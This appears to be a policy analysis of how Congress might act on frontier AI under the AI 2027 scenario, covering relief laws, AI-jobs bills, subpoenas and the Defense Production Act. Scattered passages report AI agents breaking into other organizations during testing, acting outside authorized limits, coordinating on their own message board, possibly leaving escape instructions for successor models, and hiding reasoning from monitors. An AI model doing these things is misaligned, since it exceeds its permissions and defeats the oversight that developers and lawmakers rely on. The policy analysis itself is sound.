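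Private money doesn't cover everything a government might want. Investors have no reason to pay for a federal testing center, and a company may spend less on keeping out foreign spies than the government would like. Rival companies also won't necessarily pool their computers, and pooling was the main benefit in Berg and Ho's estimate. These are arguments for a law on security, or for an appropriation much smaller than trillions of dollars.

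Investors could also stop funding AI companies, which might then ask Congress for a rescue. Judging by the 2008 financial crisis, they could get one. Congress approved $700 billion for the financial system two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, although the House voted down the first version. But a rescue would keep existing companies in business, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund a race with China.

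### The CARES Act, March 2020

*AI 2027* compares the payments it depicts for displaced workers to COVID relief. The largest relief law, the CARES Act, cost about $2.2 trillion, so Congress can approve "trillions" when enough members think they have no choice.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19 | Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, introduces the bill |
| March 22 and 23 | Democrats block it twice while they negotiate for changes |
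| March 25 | The Senate passes it 96–0 |
| March 26 | The Labor Department reports 3.3 million new unemployment claims in a week |
| March 27 | The House passes it by voice vote, and President Trump signs it |
| Mid-April | The first payments reach bank accounts |

The legislation took eight days to go from introduction to signature. It appears to have taken much longer in the official record because senators put their text into an unrelated House tax bill from January 2019, as the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House.

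Adults with incomes up to $75,000 got $1,200 each, plus $500 for each child. These payments made up about an eighth of the total. Businesses, hospitals and state governments also got large shares, so nearly every member of Congress could point to help for their constituents.

The law's closest equivalent to relief for displaced workers was an extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits. Congress also extended benefits to gig workers, whom the ordinary system leaves out. Members chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computers could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's former wages. A Congress trying to quickly help people displaced by AI would face the same limits unless states had improved their systems.

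The law passed quickly because the shock was sudden, visible and shared. Businesses and schools closed across the country within days, and nobody could plausibly blame the workers. Members did not wait for statistics to show the damage. The Senate voted the night before the record unemployment claims came out, and when Trump signed the bill, the latest available unemployment rate was February's 3.5 percent.

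This makes the payments in *AI 2027* somewhat more plausible. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment is small, but Congress has approved relief before the official figures showed any rise. The leak about Agent-4 is also sudden and visible. It is harder to believe that a scandal about a dangerous AI would lead members to send money to displaced workers when far fewer voters had lost income than in 2020.

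The same Congress was much slower the second time. House Democrats passed another relief bill in May 2020, but Senate Republicans wanted to spend less. The $600 weekly supplement expired at the end of July, when unemployment was 10.2 percent, the same rate as in Citrini's memo for June 2028. Trump signed the next major relief law on December 27, nine months after the first. It paid $600 per adult, half as much as the first law.

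Readers of Citrini's memo who expected help to be too small and too late therefore have a precedent. Democrats passed a third round of stimulus payments, $1,400 per person, in March 2021, when they held the White House and both chambers. They used reconciliation and got no Republican votes.

### Slow job losses

AI is more likely to displace workers gradually, company by company, than to close the economy in a week. Early in the pandemic, unemployment rose by about ten percentage points between March and April 2020. In *AI 2027* it rises by about one point over a year. Economists and politicians could argue for months about how much of that rise AI had caused.

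Import competition is a closer comparison. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to retrain and support workers who lost jobs to trade. Workers had to petition the government, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. The program lasted for decades but never became a general safety net. In July 2022, Congress allowed the program's authority to accept new groups of workers to lapse.

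Proving that AI caused a job loss may be harder than proving that offshoring did. A factory's move abroad is easy to see, but a company can adopt AI and stop hiring, and a graduate who never gets an offer has no layoff to report. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs next.

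Congress also has less to respond to so far. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment, but nearly 80 percent of Americans polled that month called protecting workers in the age of AI very or extremely important. That concern gives members a reason to introduce bills, but it doesn't put them under the pressure they faced in March 2020.

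### Bills for displaced workers

GovAI, a research center on AI policy, counted six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Most would collect data or support training, and none would send money to every displaced worker. Later sponsors have proposed larger sums and new taxes on AI companies. None of the bills in this table had become law by early December 2026.

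| Bill | Main sponsor | Date | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act | Ron Wyden (D) | July 2025 | Overhaul unemployment insurance | In committee |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Jim Banks (R) | December 2025 | Measure and forecast AI's effects on jobs | Introduced |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | Dick Durbin (D) | February 2026 | Fund retraining grants | Introduced |
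| AI Workforce Training Act | Josh Gottheimer (D) | February 2026 | Give companies a tax credit for AI training | In committee |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, House version | Steven Horsford (D) | June 2026 | Require major companies and federal agencies to report AI layoffs | Introduced |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Mark Warner (D) | July 2026 | Create a national board to support training | Introduced |
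| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Greg Casar (D) | August 2026 | Tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs | Introduced |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Mark Kelly (D) | September 2026 | Create a trust fund for training and a stronger safety net | Introduced |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Ron Wyden (D) | October 2026 | Extend unemployment benefits and pay workers while they retrain | Draft |

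The training bills are small compared with the job losses in the scenarios. Durbin's would add $40 million a year for grants to help dislocated workers, according to congress.wiki. That is about $24 for each of the 1.7 million extra unemployed people in *AI 2027*. A bill from Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give employers a credit for 30 percent of their AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year, Fortune (2026) reports. The credit could help people keep their jobs, but it would not help those who have already been laid off.

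Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a new Work Protection Administration that would offset layoffs by creating jobs directly, funded by a tax on large AI companies. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters also emphasize that the industry would pay for his fund. Taxing AI companies settles who should pay, but it also gives those companies a reason to fight the bill. The CARES Act didn't face this opposition because Congress borrowed the money.

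Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed the largest transfer. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require the biggest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their equity into a public fund, according to a summary of the act. The summary cites Alaska's oil fund, which paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. If everyone received a dividend, the government would not have to decide who had lost a job to AI, but much of the money would go to people who had not lost one.

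Wyden's October draft comes closest to the relief in *AI 2027*. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, rather than the current standard of up to 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, Blake reports. Workers displaced by technological change could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a separate allowance for gig workers and others not covered by ordinary unemployment benefits. Wyden also drafted a tax on data center operators to help pay for aid to workers.

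Wyden will take over the Finance Committee in January 2027, so the draft should at least get a hearing if he wants one. His first priorities are restoring health insurance subsidies and reversing cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). Both are expensive, and he hadn't said how Democrats would pay for them. Relief for workers, most of whom haven't lost their jobs yet, may have to wait.

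The best argument for acting early is that the longer benefits would start automatically, so members would not have to negotiate them during a crisis, as they failed to do for most of 2020. In Citrini's scenario, unemployment of 10.2 percent would be well above the trigger. In *AI 2027*, unemployment rises by one point, which would reach the trigger only if it had started at 7.5 percent. Some displaced workers could still get support while retraining, but Congress would have to vote again to send the broader payments in the story.

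## Oversight letters and subpoenas

Congress can question an AI company without passing a bill or spending money, but usually only the majority party can force an answer. In *AI 2027*, Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and alignment researchers in October 2027. Members of the real Congress have written to OpenAI and Anthropic many times since 2024, but by early December 2026 no committee had publicly subpoenaed either company.

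### From a letter to contempt

| Tool, weakest first | Who can use it | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual members | Any member of Congress | Bad publicity |
| Letter from a committee chair | The chair, always from the majority party | A hearing or a subpoena |
| Voluntary interview | A committee, if the witness agrees | A subpoena |
| Subpoena | A committee, or its chair where the rules allow | A contempt vote |
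| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Prosecution or a court order |

Oversight letters aren't legally binding, but companies take a committee chair's letters more seriously than other members' because the chair can follow them with a subpoena. A company hoping to avoid a subpoena may offer a voluntary interview, in which committee staff question a witness in private and keep a transcript. The witness usually isn't under oath, but knowingly lying to Congress is still a crime.

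Most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone. Many Senate chairs need either the consent of the committee's senior minority member or a committee vote, which the majority can normally win. The minority occasionally wins a subpoena vote too, as in July 2025, when three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats in an 8–2 vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

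If a witness defies a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who may seek up to a year in jail. The chamber can also ask a judge to order the witness to comply. Prosecution may punish a witness without producing any information. Steve Bannon spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and never testified before the committee.

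### How long enforcement takes

The Senate's case against Backpage, a classified advertising website that sex traffickers used, shows how long a company can delay complying with a subpoena. On October 1, 2015, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for documents on how the site screened advertisements. He refused. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and in August a judge ordered him to comply. The Supreme Court rejected his request for a delay on September 13, more than 11 months after the subpoena.

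No senator opposed that lawsuit. Opponents of a future one could filibuster the resolution authorizing it.

Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is harder. The President can claim executive privilege, a right to keep some advice and deliberations confidential. If an official withholds information because the President claimed privilege, the Justice Department won't prosecute. The statute the Senate used against Backpage also generally excludes officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

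In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. The White House told him not to testify, and the House sued. He answered questions in June 2021, under a different President.

### Could the subpoenas in *AI 2027* matter in time?

The Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 in the same month as the leak, so the subpoenas would have to produce something within weeks to affect the vote. If OpenBrain resisted for as long as Backpage did and kept up its September 2027 pace, it would make about 50 years of algorithmic progress before it had to hand over any documents.

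Most witnesses don't resist for that long. Executives usually negotiate, and their lawyers hand over documents in batches, starting with the least damaging. Officials sometimes do the same. The Justice Department first delivered Epstein records 17 days after the committee's August 2025 subpoena, but most of the pages were already public.

The researchers are the most likely to provide useful evidence in October. Some already want to talk, and a subpoena would give them a legal answer if their employer invoked a confidentiality agreement. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified voluntarily to a Senate subcommittee about three weeks after *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on documents she had taken.

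OpenBrain's researchers would be harder to question in public. By October 2027 the government requires them to have security clearances, so they might have to discuss Agent-4 in a closed session. Members of Congress could still learn about the danger in time to press the White House, but they probably couldn't use a subpoena to get a reluctant official's records before the vote.

### Letters on frontier AI

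The letters in this table show what members have asked for and how companies and House leaders responded.

| Date | Sender | Demand | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | Five senators | OpenAI's plans for safety and for employees who raise concerns | August 13, 2024 | OpenAI replied within two weeks |
| March 13, 2025 | Jim Jordan, Republican chair of House Judiciary | Records from 16 technology companies on whether the Biden administration pressed them to censor AI | March 27, 2025 | No public subpoena to OpenAI or Anthropic |
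| November 26, 2025 | Andrew Garbarino, Republican chair of House Homeland Security | Testimony from Anthropic's chief executive on Chinese hackers' use of Claude | Hearing on December 17, 2025 | Anthropic sent another employee |
| August 10, 2026 | 19 House Democrats | Sworn hearings with AI chief executives | Immediately | In September the Speaker favored self-regulation |
| August 10, 2026 | 29 House Democrats to OpenAI, 22 to Anthropic | Answers and logs on AI agents that broke into other companies | August 24 for OpenAI | Both replied without the logs |
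| October 29, 2026 | 20 House Democrats | OpenAI's reasons for firing three safety researchers | November 13, 2026 | Unclear |

Four Democrats and an independent sent the 2024 letter, which asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, stop using agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it, and let the government test its next major model before release. OpenAI repeated the 20 percent promise in its reply. Altman also announced that the company was working to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model.

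This may be the best result any of these letters achieved, but the senators can't take full credit. OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms in May after press coverage, and its talks with the institute may have begun before the letter.

The August 2026 letters followed the disclosure that AI agents from both companies had broken into other organizations during testing. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking him to work with committees on immediate public hearings where chief executives would testify under oath. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that Congress had so far "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. Democrats chaired no committees, so he had to ask the Speaker for sworn testimony that a committee chair could have demanded.

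In *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, also led a letter to OpenAI about how it had monitored its agents. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the letter's 23 questions was whether a model had left instructions to help a later model escape its constraints.

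Representative Greg Casar called both companies' replies insufficient. He said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits. He gave both companies until September 15 to respond again, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

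A more serious omission from OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar was that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. *The New York Times* reported the warnings a month after the reply. Casar and 19 colleagues raised the omission in their October letter, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A letter let OpenAI decide what was relevant, whereas a subpoena for internal messages about monitoring might have uncovered the warnings.

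Senators also use letters to argue for a bill or a point of view. On September 9, Richard Blumenthal asked Altman for records about the Hugging Face attack. He described AI agents that had set up their own message board and planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys, and he accused OpenAI of restricting an independent audit. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026) links these complaints to the mandatory testing bill he had introduced with Hawley.

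In October, by contrast, Bernie Moreno, the Ohio Republican who had defended the moratorium on state laws, criticized Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an "alarmist approach" to AI and called his comments "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’*. An executive who warns Congress about AI can therefore expect letters both from members who want more disclosure and from members who think the warnings go too far.

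### Subpoenas to companies that build frontier AI

Congress has subpoenaed some frontier developers, but not about the safety of their models. In February 2023 Jordan subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple over contacts with the government about moderating online content. Alphabet owns Google, which builds some of the most capable AI models. The Federal Trade Commission, not Congress, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

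The Nvidia scandal shows how much more a chair can get than an ordinary member. In November 2026, three Republican House chairs asked Jensen Huang to respond by November 11 and attend a closed session on November 18, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Seek Nvidia CEO Briefing as Subpoena Prospect Emerges* (2026). On November 10, one of them, Brian Mast of Florida, said he was prepared to subpoena Huang if he didn't respond (ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

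Hendrix and Jackson report that by November 24 the House committees had scheduled transcribed interviews with Huang for December 1 and with Nvidia's general counsel for December 2. Huang then testified to the Senate on December 3. Casar had asked in August for AI chief executives to testify and was still writing letters at the end of October.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Huang's case involved suspected Chinese intelligence and a personal scandal, which gave both parties reason to act. It still suggests that the threat of a subpoena can bring in a chief executive within weeks, without a court fight. The threat worked less well on the administration. Senators had expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the December 3 hearing, but by late November he was no longer on the witness list.

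### Autumn 2026 as a partial test

Two events in the autumn of 2026 resembled the leak in *AI 2027*. The first was OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which Nolan (2026) covered on October 5 in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. The second was a November 24 report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release.

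OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at an outside safety group. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

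Casar and his colleagues wrote to Altman on October 29, more than three weeks after the firings became public. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted OpenAI to extend its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. No committee is known to have subpoenaed the researchers, although two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and could have been valuable witnesses.

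The firings revealed much less than the leaked memo in *AI 2027*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a press leak and addressed their concerns to OpenAI's own safety bodies. They wrote mostly about whether employees could still speak freely and work with outside experts. This gave Congress a labor dispute with safety implications to respond to, but no new evidence that a model was working against its developer.

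The November report resembled the story more closely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, including some that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some employees wanted their companies to stop training new models.

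By the next day in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), four senators had demanded action. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside AI companies, and Bernie Sanders for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up, and Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year. All four belong to the Democratic caucus, which fits the story's description of opposition members as the most alarmed.

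By December 4, Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Work on the SAFE AI Act had begun before the report came out. The main hearing on an AI company in those ten days was about Nvidia's chips, and no subpoena over the companies' internal models had become public.

| | *AI 2027*, October 2027 | November 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An internal memo and test results | Accounts from unnamed sources |
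| Problem | One model may be working against its company | Several unreleased models are hard to control |
| Response from industry | The United States has to win an arms race | Both companies acknowledge risks and may slow down |
| Response from Congress | Subpoenas and calls to stop AI | Statements, a bill and calls to pause AI |
| Control of Congress | Not stated | The President's party, with the opposition due to take over |

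In the checkable version of the prediction, Congress has 31 days from publication to issue a subpoena. For the November report the deadline is December 25, so it is too early to count the lack of a subpoena as a failure. The week of the report also included Thanksgiving.

The companies' candor may have reduced demand for a subpoena. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company. The companies in the story don't offer to delay or withhold their models.

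Members had reacted similarly to Jacob Coxon's warning in September. A House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026), and lawmakers called for new rules (Reuters, *'AI could kill all humans'*, 2026). But no committee publicly subpoenaed an AI developer.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats who could only write letters to OpenAI in 2026 will be in the party with subpoena power from January 3, 2027. Blumenthal, for example, has been the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which investigated Backpage. If he becomes its chair, he could subpoena the records he requested from Altman in September.

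Party control matters most for the administration officials on the story's list. Republican chairs have been willing to investigate Nvidia, and some Republicans also asked what the government had told Nvidia's board before the board reinstated Huang. But a chair has less reason to compel testimony that could embarrass a President of the same party. Democrats have already promised to investigate Lutnick, and Andy Kim of New Jersey wants him and the Treasury secretary to testify under oath.

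The new majority will still have limited power to enforce subpoenas. Federal prosecutors will work for President Trump until January 2029 and could decline to charge anyone Congress holds in contempt. House Democrats can authorize a lawsuit on their own, but Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. House subpoenas also expire at the end of each Congress, so the new chairs would have to reissue any they wanted to keep.

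Investigators will also have to divide their time between AI safety and other subjects. The investigations that Democrats announced on November 23, the day of Huang's reinstatement, were all about Nvidia, according to Hendrix and Jackson's list. The report on the companies' internal models came out the next day. A chair with a small staff may prefer to investigate corruption and chip smuggling, because those are easier to explain to voters than a model's hidden reasoning.

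### The proposed Senate select committee

A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time. According to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee on September 29, 2026, to coordinate AI policy in the Senate. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, revived the idea after the election.

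In a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the contest for Senate majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day of the new Congress (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human involvement. He also proposed a select committee with the power and resources to help the Senate keep up with AI and to keep a "constant spotlight" on it.

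The argument for a single Senate panel on AI is that the subject now falls under several committees. Commerce handles technology companies, Armed Services handles military AI, and Judiciary handles much of liability law. A single panel could hire technical staff, get them security clearances and follow one company for months. Its members would also know more about AI than senators who deal with it only at occasional hearings.

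The main objection to a select committee is that creating one would take time, while existing committees can begin work without waiting. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Democrats as debating how to set guardrails quickly. Creating the committee would also take a resolution that opponents can filibuster, so Democrats would again need Republican votes. Hickenlooper may have made those votes harder to get by writing that the committee would help with "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".

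Existing chairs also have reason to resist. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, has her own plan for frontier AI and probably wouldn't welcome a rival panel. Hickenlooper tried to address this by proposing that the new panel complement the existing committees. But if the panel could only investigate, it would have the same weakness as the House committee on China, which can't advance bills.

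The Senate voted 77–0 to create the Watergate committee on February 7, 1973, and public hearings began just over three months later, on May 17. On the same schedule, an AI committee created in February 2027 would have been holding public hearings for about five months when the leak occurs in *AI 2027*.

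## The argument that the executive branch can act without Congress

Scenario writers rarely explain why Congress has such a small part. *AI 2027* comes closest, in its footnote on why Congress can't stop OpenBrain. Together, the footnote and the plot suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Decisive events take months, while legislation takes years. By October 2027, OpenBrain's worried researchers warn of "years of progress happening in weeks".
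2. Few members of Congress know what happens inside the leading companies. The footnote calls them "too out of the loop".
3. The President already has the authority he needs, through contracts, export controls and the Defense Production Act (DPA).
4. Private investors supply the money, so nobody has to ask Congress for an appropriation.
5. Congress won't block the President in time. OpenBrain escapes regulation in July 2027 because it has "enough buy-in from the President".

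If all five claims were true, a writer could leave Congress out without changing the ending. The argument depends most on the President's existing authority. If he needs a new law to do what the plot requires, Congress matters even if it is slow or uninformed.

### Who plays Congress in the exercises

Kokotajlo and his colleagues developed their story partly through tabletop exercises, where it is easy to forget an institution that nobody plays. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise led by a member of their team, with about a dozen players. Adler played the AI, one man played the entire AI safety community, and others played the President and his chief of staff. Adler mentions nobody playing Congress, though he doesn't list every role. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, long enough for Congress to pass an urgent law.

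RAND, a policy research organization, runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which players act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the President. This is a sensible way to study how a President gets advice, but it can't show that Congress would be irrelevant, because the format excludes Congress.

Other exercise designers have included Congress. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes a description of five exercises, held before the 2024 election, on how a President might abuse his power. The 175 participants included former members of both chambers, and players represented Congress, the courts and state governments. The organizers needed those roles because they wanted to know who could check a President, and an AI exercise on the same question would need them too.

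### Laws that passed quickly

The CARES Act took eight days, and Congress has passed other major laws within weeks.

| Law | Starting point | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of force after the September 11 attacks | The attacks, September 11, 2001 | September 18, 2001 | 7 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | The attacks, September 11, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 |
| Law preventing a national rail strike | President Biden's request, November 28, 2022 | December 2, 2022 | 4 |
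| Law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban | Bill introduced, March 5, 2024 | April 24, 2024 | 50 |
| Stopgap funding law for fiscal 2027 | Draft dated August 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 31 |

The stopgap passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It mostly continued existing policy, so it is weak evidence that Congress could regulate AI in a month.

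The TikTok law is a better comparison, because Congress acted against a powerful technology company on national security grounds. It was enacted 50 days after the bill was introduced. At that speed, a bill introduced on October 1, 2027 would become law on November 20, which is too late for the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 but before the leaders of Congress start taking advice from Agent-5 in December. The 50-day figure is somewhat misleading, however, because members had been drafting TikTok bills for years.

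All five laws also had the President's support. The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that legislation takes years, but it supports the narrower claim that Congress rarely legislates quickly against a President's wishes. In *AI 2027*, the President supports OpenBrain.

### What members of Congress would know

*AI 2027* probably leaves too many members of Congress uninformed. In February 2027 the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company, after Chinese spies steal Agent-2. If an intelligence agency carried out the attacks as a covert action, the law would require the President to tell the congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he could limit the notice to eight members: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and each party's senior member on each intelligence committee. If the military carried out the attacks, the armed services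 committees would normally get notice within 48 hours. Either way, at least a few members would know that OpenBrain had a model important enough for China to steal and for the President to retaliate over.

Members of Congress who are briefed on a secret AI program might not be able to do much about it. In 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on a warrantless surveillance program. He told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he couldn't properly evaluate the program because secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers. The public learned about the program more than two years later. A senator briefed on Agent-2, an AI system in "AI 2027", could have the same problem with a technology that is harder to understand.

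Reports on AI have also tended to go to the executive branch. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Congress could require the executive branch to disclose more. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed rules for the Pentagon's purchases of shares in private companies, including an oversight board and briefings to Congress (Williams 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Such briefings would be useful if the Pentagon ever bought part of a frontier AI developer. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress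 and the Pentagon, so members can't assume that officials will volunteer what Congress needs to know.

"Out of the loop" thus fairly describes most members, but not the party leaders and intelligence committees, who also have the most influence over which bills reach a vote.

### Contracts and export controls

Export controls are the best support for the claim that the President needs no new law. The main statute, from 2018, has no expiry date. A President can tighten restrictions on chip sales without a vote in Congress, as the White House does in the story in August 2027. But these powers cover what leaves the country and don't give the President general control over how an American company trains its models.

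Contracts need both the company's agreement and money from Congress. In the story, the Pentagon starts contracting directly with OpenBrain in late 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that the Pentagon couldn't use money from the stopgap actually in force at that time to start new programs or sign multiyear contracts. Officials could still have put OpenBrain's work under an existing program.

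The White House then expands the contract in October 2027, the first month of a new fiscal year. In October 2025 much of the government was shut down, and in October 2026 it was running on stopgap funding. Another shutdown or stopgap would make it difficult to start a large new project. But creating the Oversight Committee would cost very little, so that part of the plot would probably still be possible.

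### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA dates from 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain:

- Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. He first has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.
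- Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production.
- Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

A footnote in *AI 2027* describes a realistic use of Title I of the Defense Production Act, in which the Pentagon gives its OpenBrain contract a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the act. Suppliers have to fill DX orders first, so OpenBrain could get chips for its Pentagon work ahead of its rivals without the government seizing anything.

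The August 2027 contingency plan goes much further. Officials consider using the act to "take trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain". The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Title I still lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and his lawyers could argue that this includes computing power. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

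In the slowdown ending, the rival companies cooperate and don't sue, so the President hardly needs Title I. The DPA might still help by protecting voluntary agreements among competitors from antitrust claims.

Real companies might not be so cooperative. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. It labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead, and Anthropic sued in March. That dispute was about how the military could use a model, and a demand to hand over data centers would give a company much more reason to sue.

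### When the act expires

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for only a few months at a time.

| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Main powers lapse | None |
| November 12, 2025 | President signs a stopgap law | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | President signs another stopgap | December 11, 2026 |

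The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update give the dates of the first two extensions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the latest. Unless Congress acts again, the Act's main powers will end on December 11, before the first major government decision that *AI 2027* places in 2027.

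Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act again. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and even the 2025 lapse lasted only about six weeks. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but companies still have to honor existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. So OpenBrain would keep its DX rating if the Pentagon had signed the contract before the lapse. The power to arrange voluntary agreements doesn't expire.

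Congress could also renew the act with new limits. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to September 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. As of August, no senator had introduced a companion bill. The emergency requirement is a weak limit, because the President can declare a national emergency himself. The bill also contains a stricter limit, as does an amendment to the defense bill posted by the House Rules Committee (2026). This limit would stop a President from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

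A one-year limit would do little to stop OpenBrain, which needs only a few months. But the vote shows that members of both parties are willing to revise the President's powers before a crisis, when they have time.

### If private money ran out

OpenBrain can ignore Congress's power over spending as long as investors keep funding it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* classifies 35 past American innovations by who led them. The government led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the AI developments. The groups are small, but the contrast is relevant because AI has mostly been a private business, while the data centers it now requires cost as much as a megaproject.

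If investors withdrew, the President couldn't replace their funding with money he already controls. Congress put $1 billion into the Defense Production Act fund in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists awards of up to $592 million from it, mostly for coal plants. That leaves roughly $408 million, about 0.4 percent of the $100 billion that OpenBrain's data centers had cost by late 2025.

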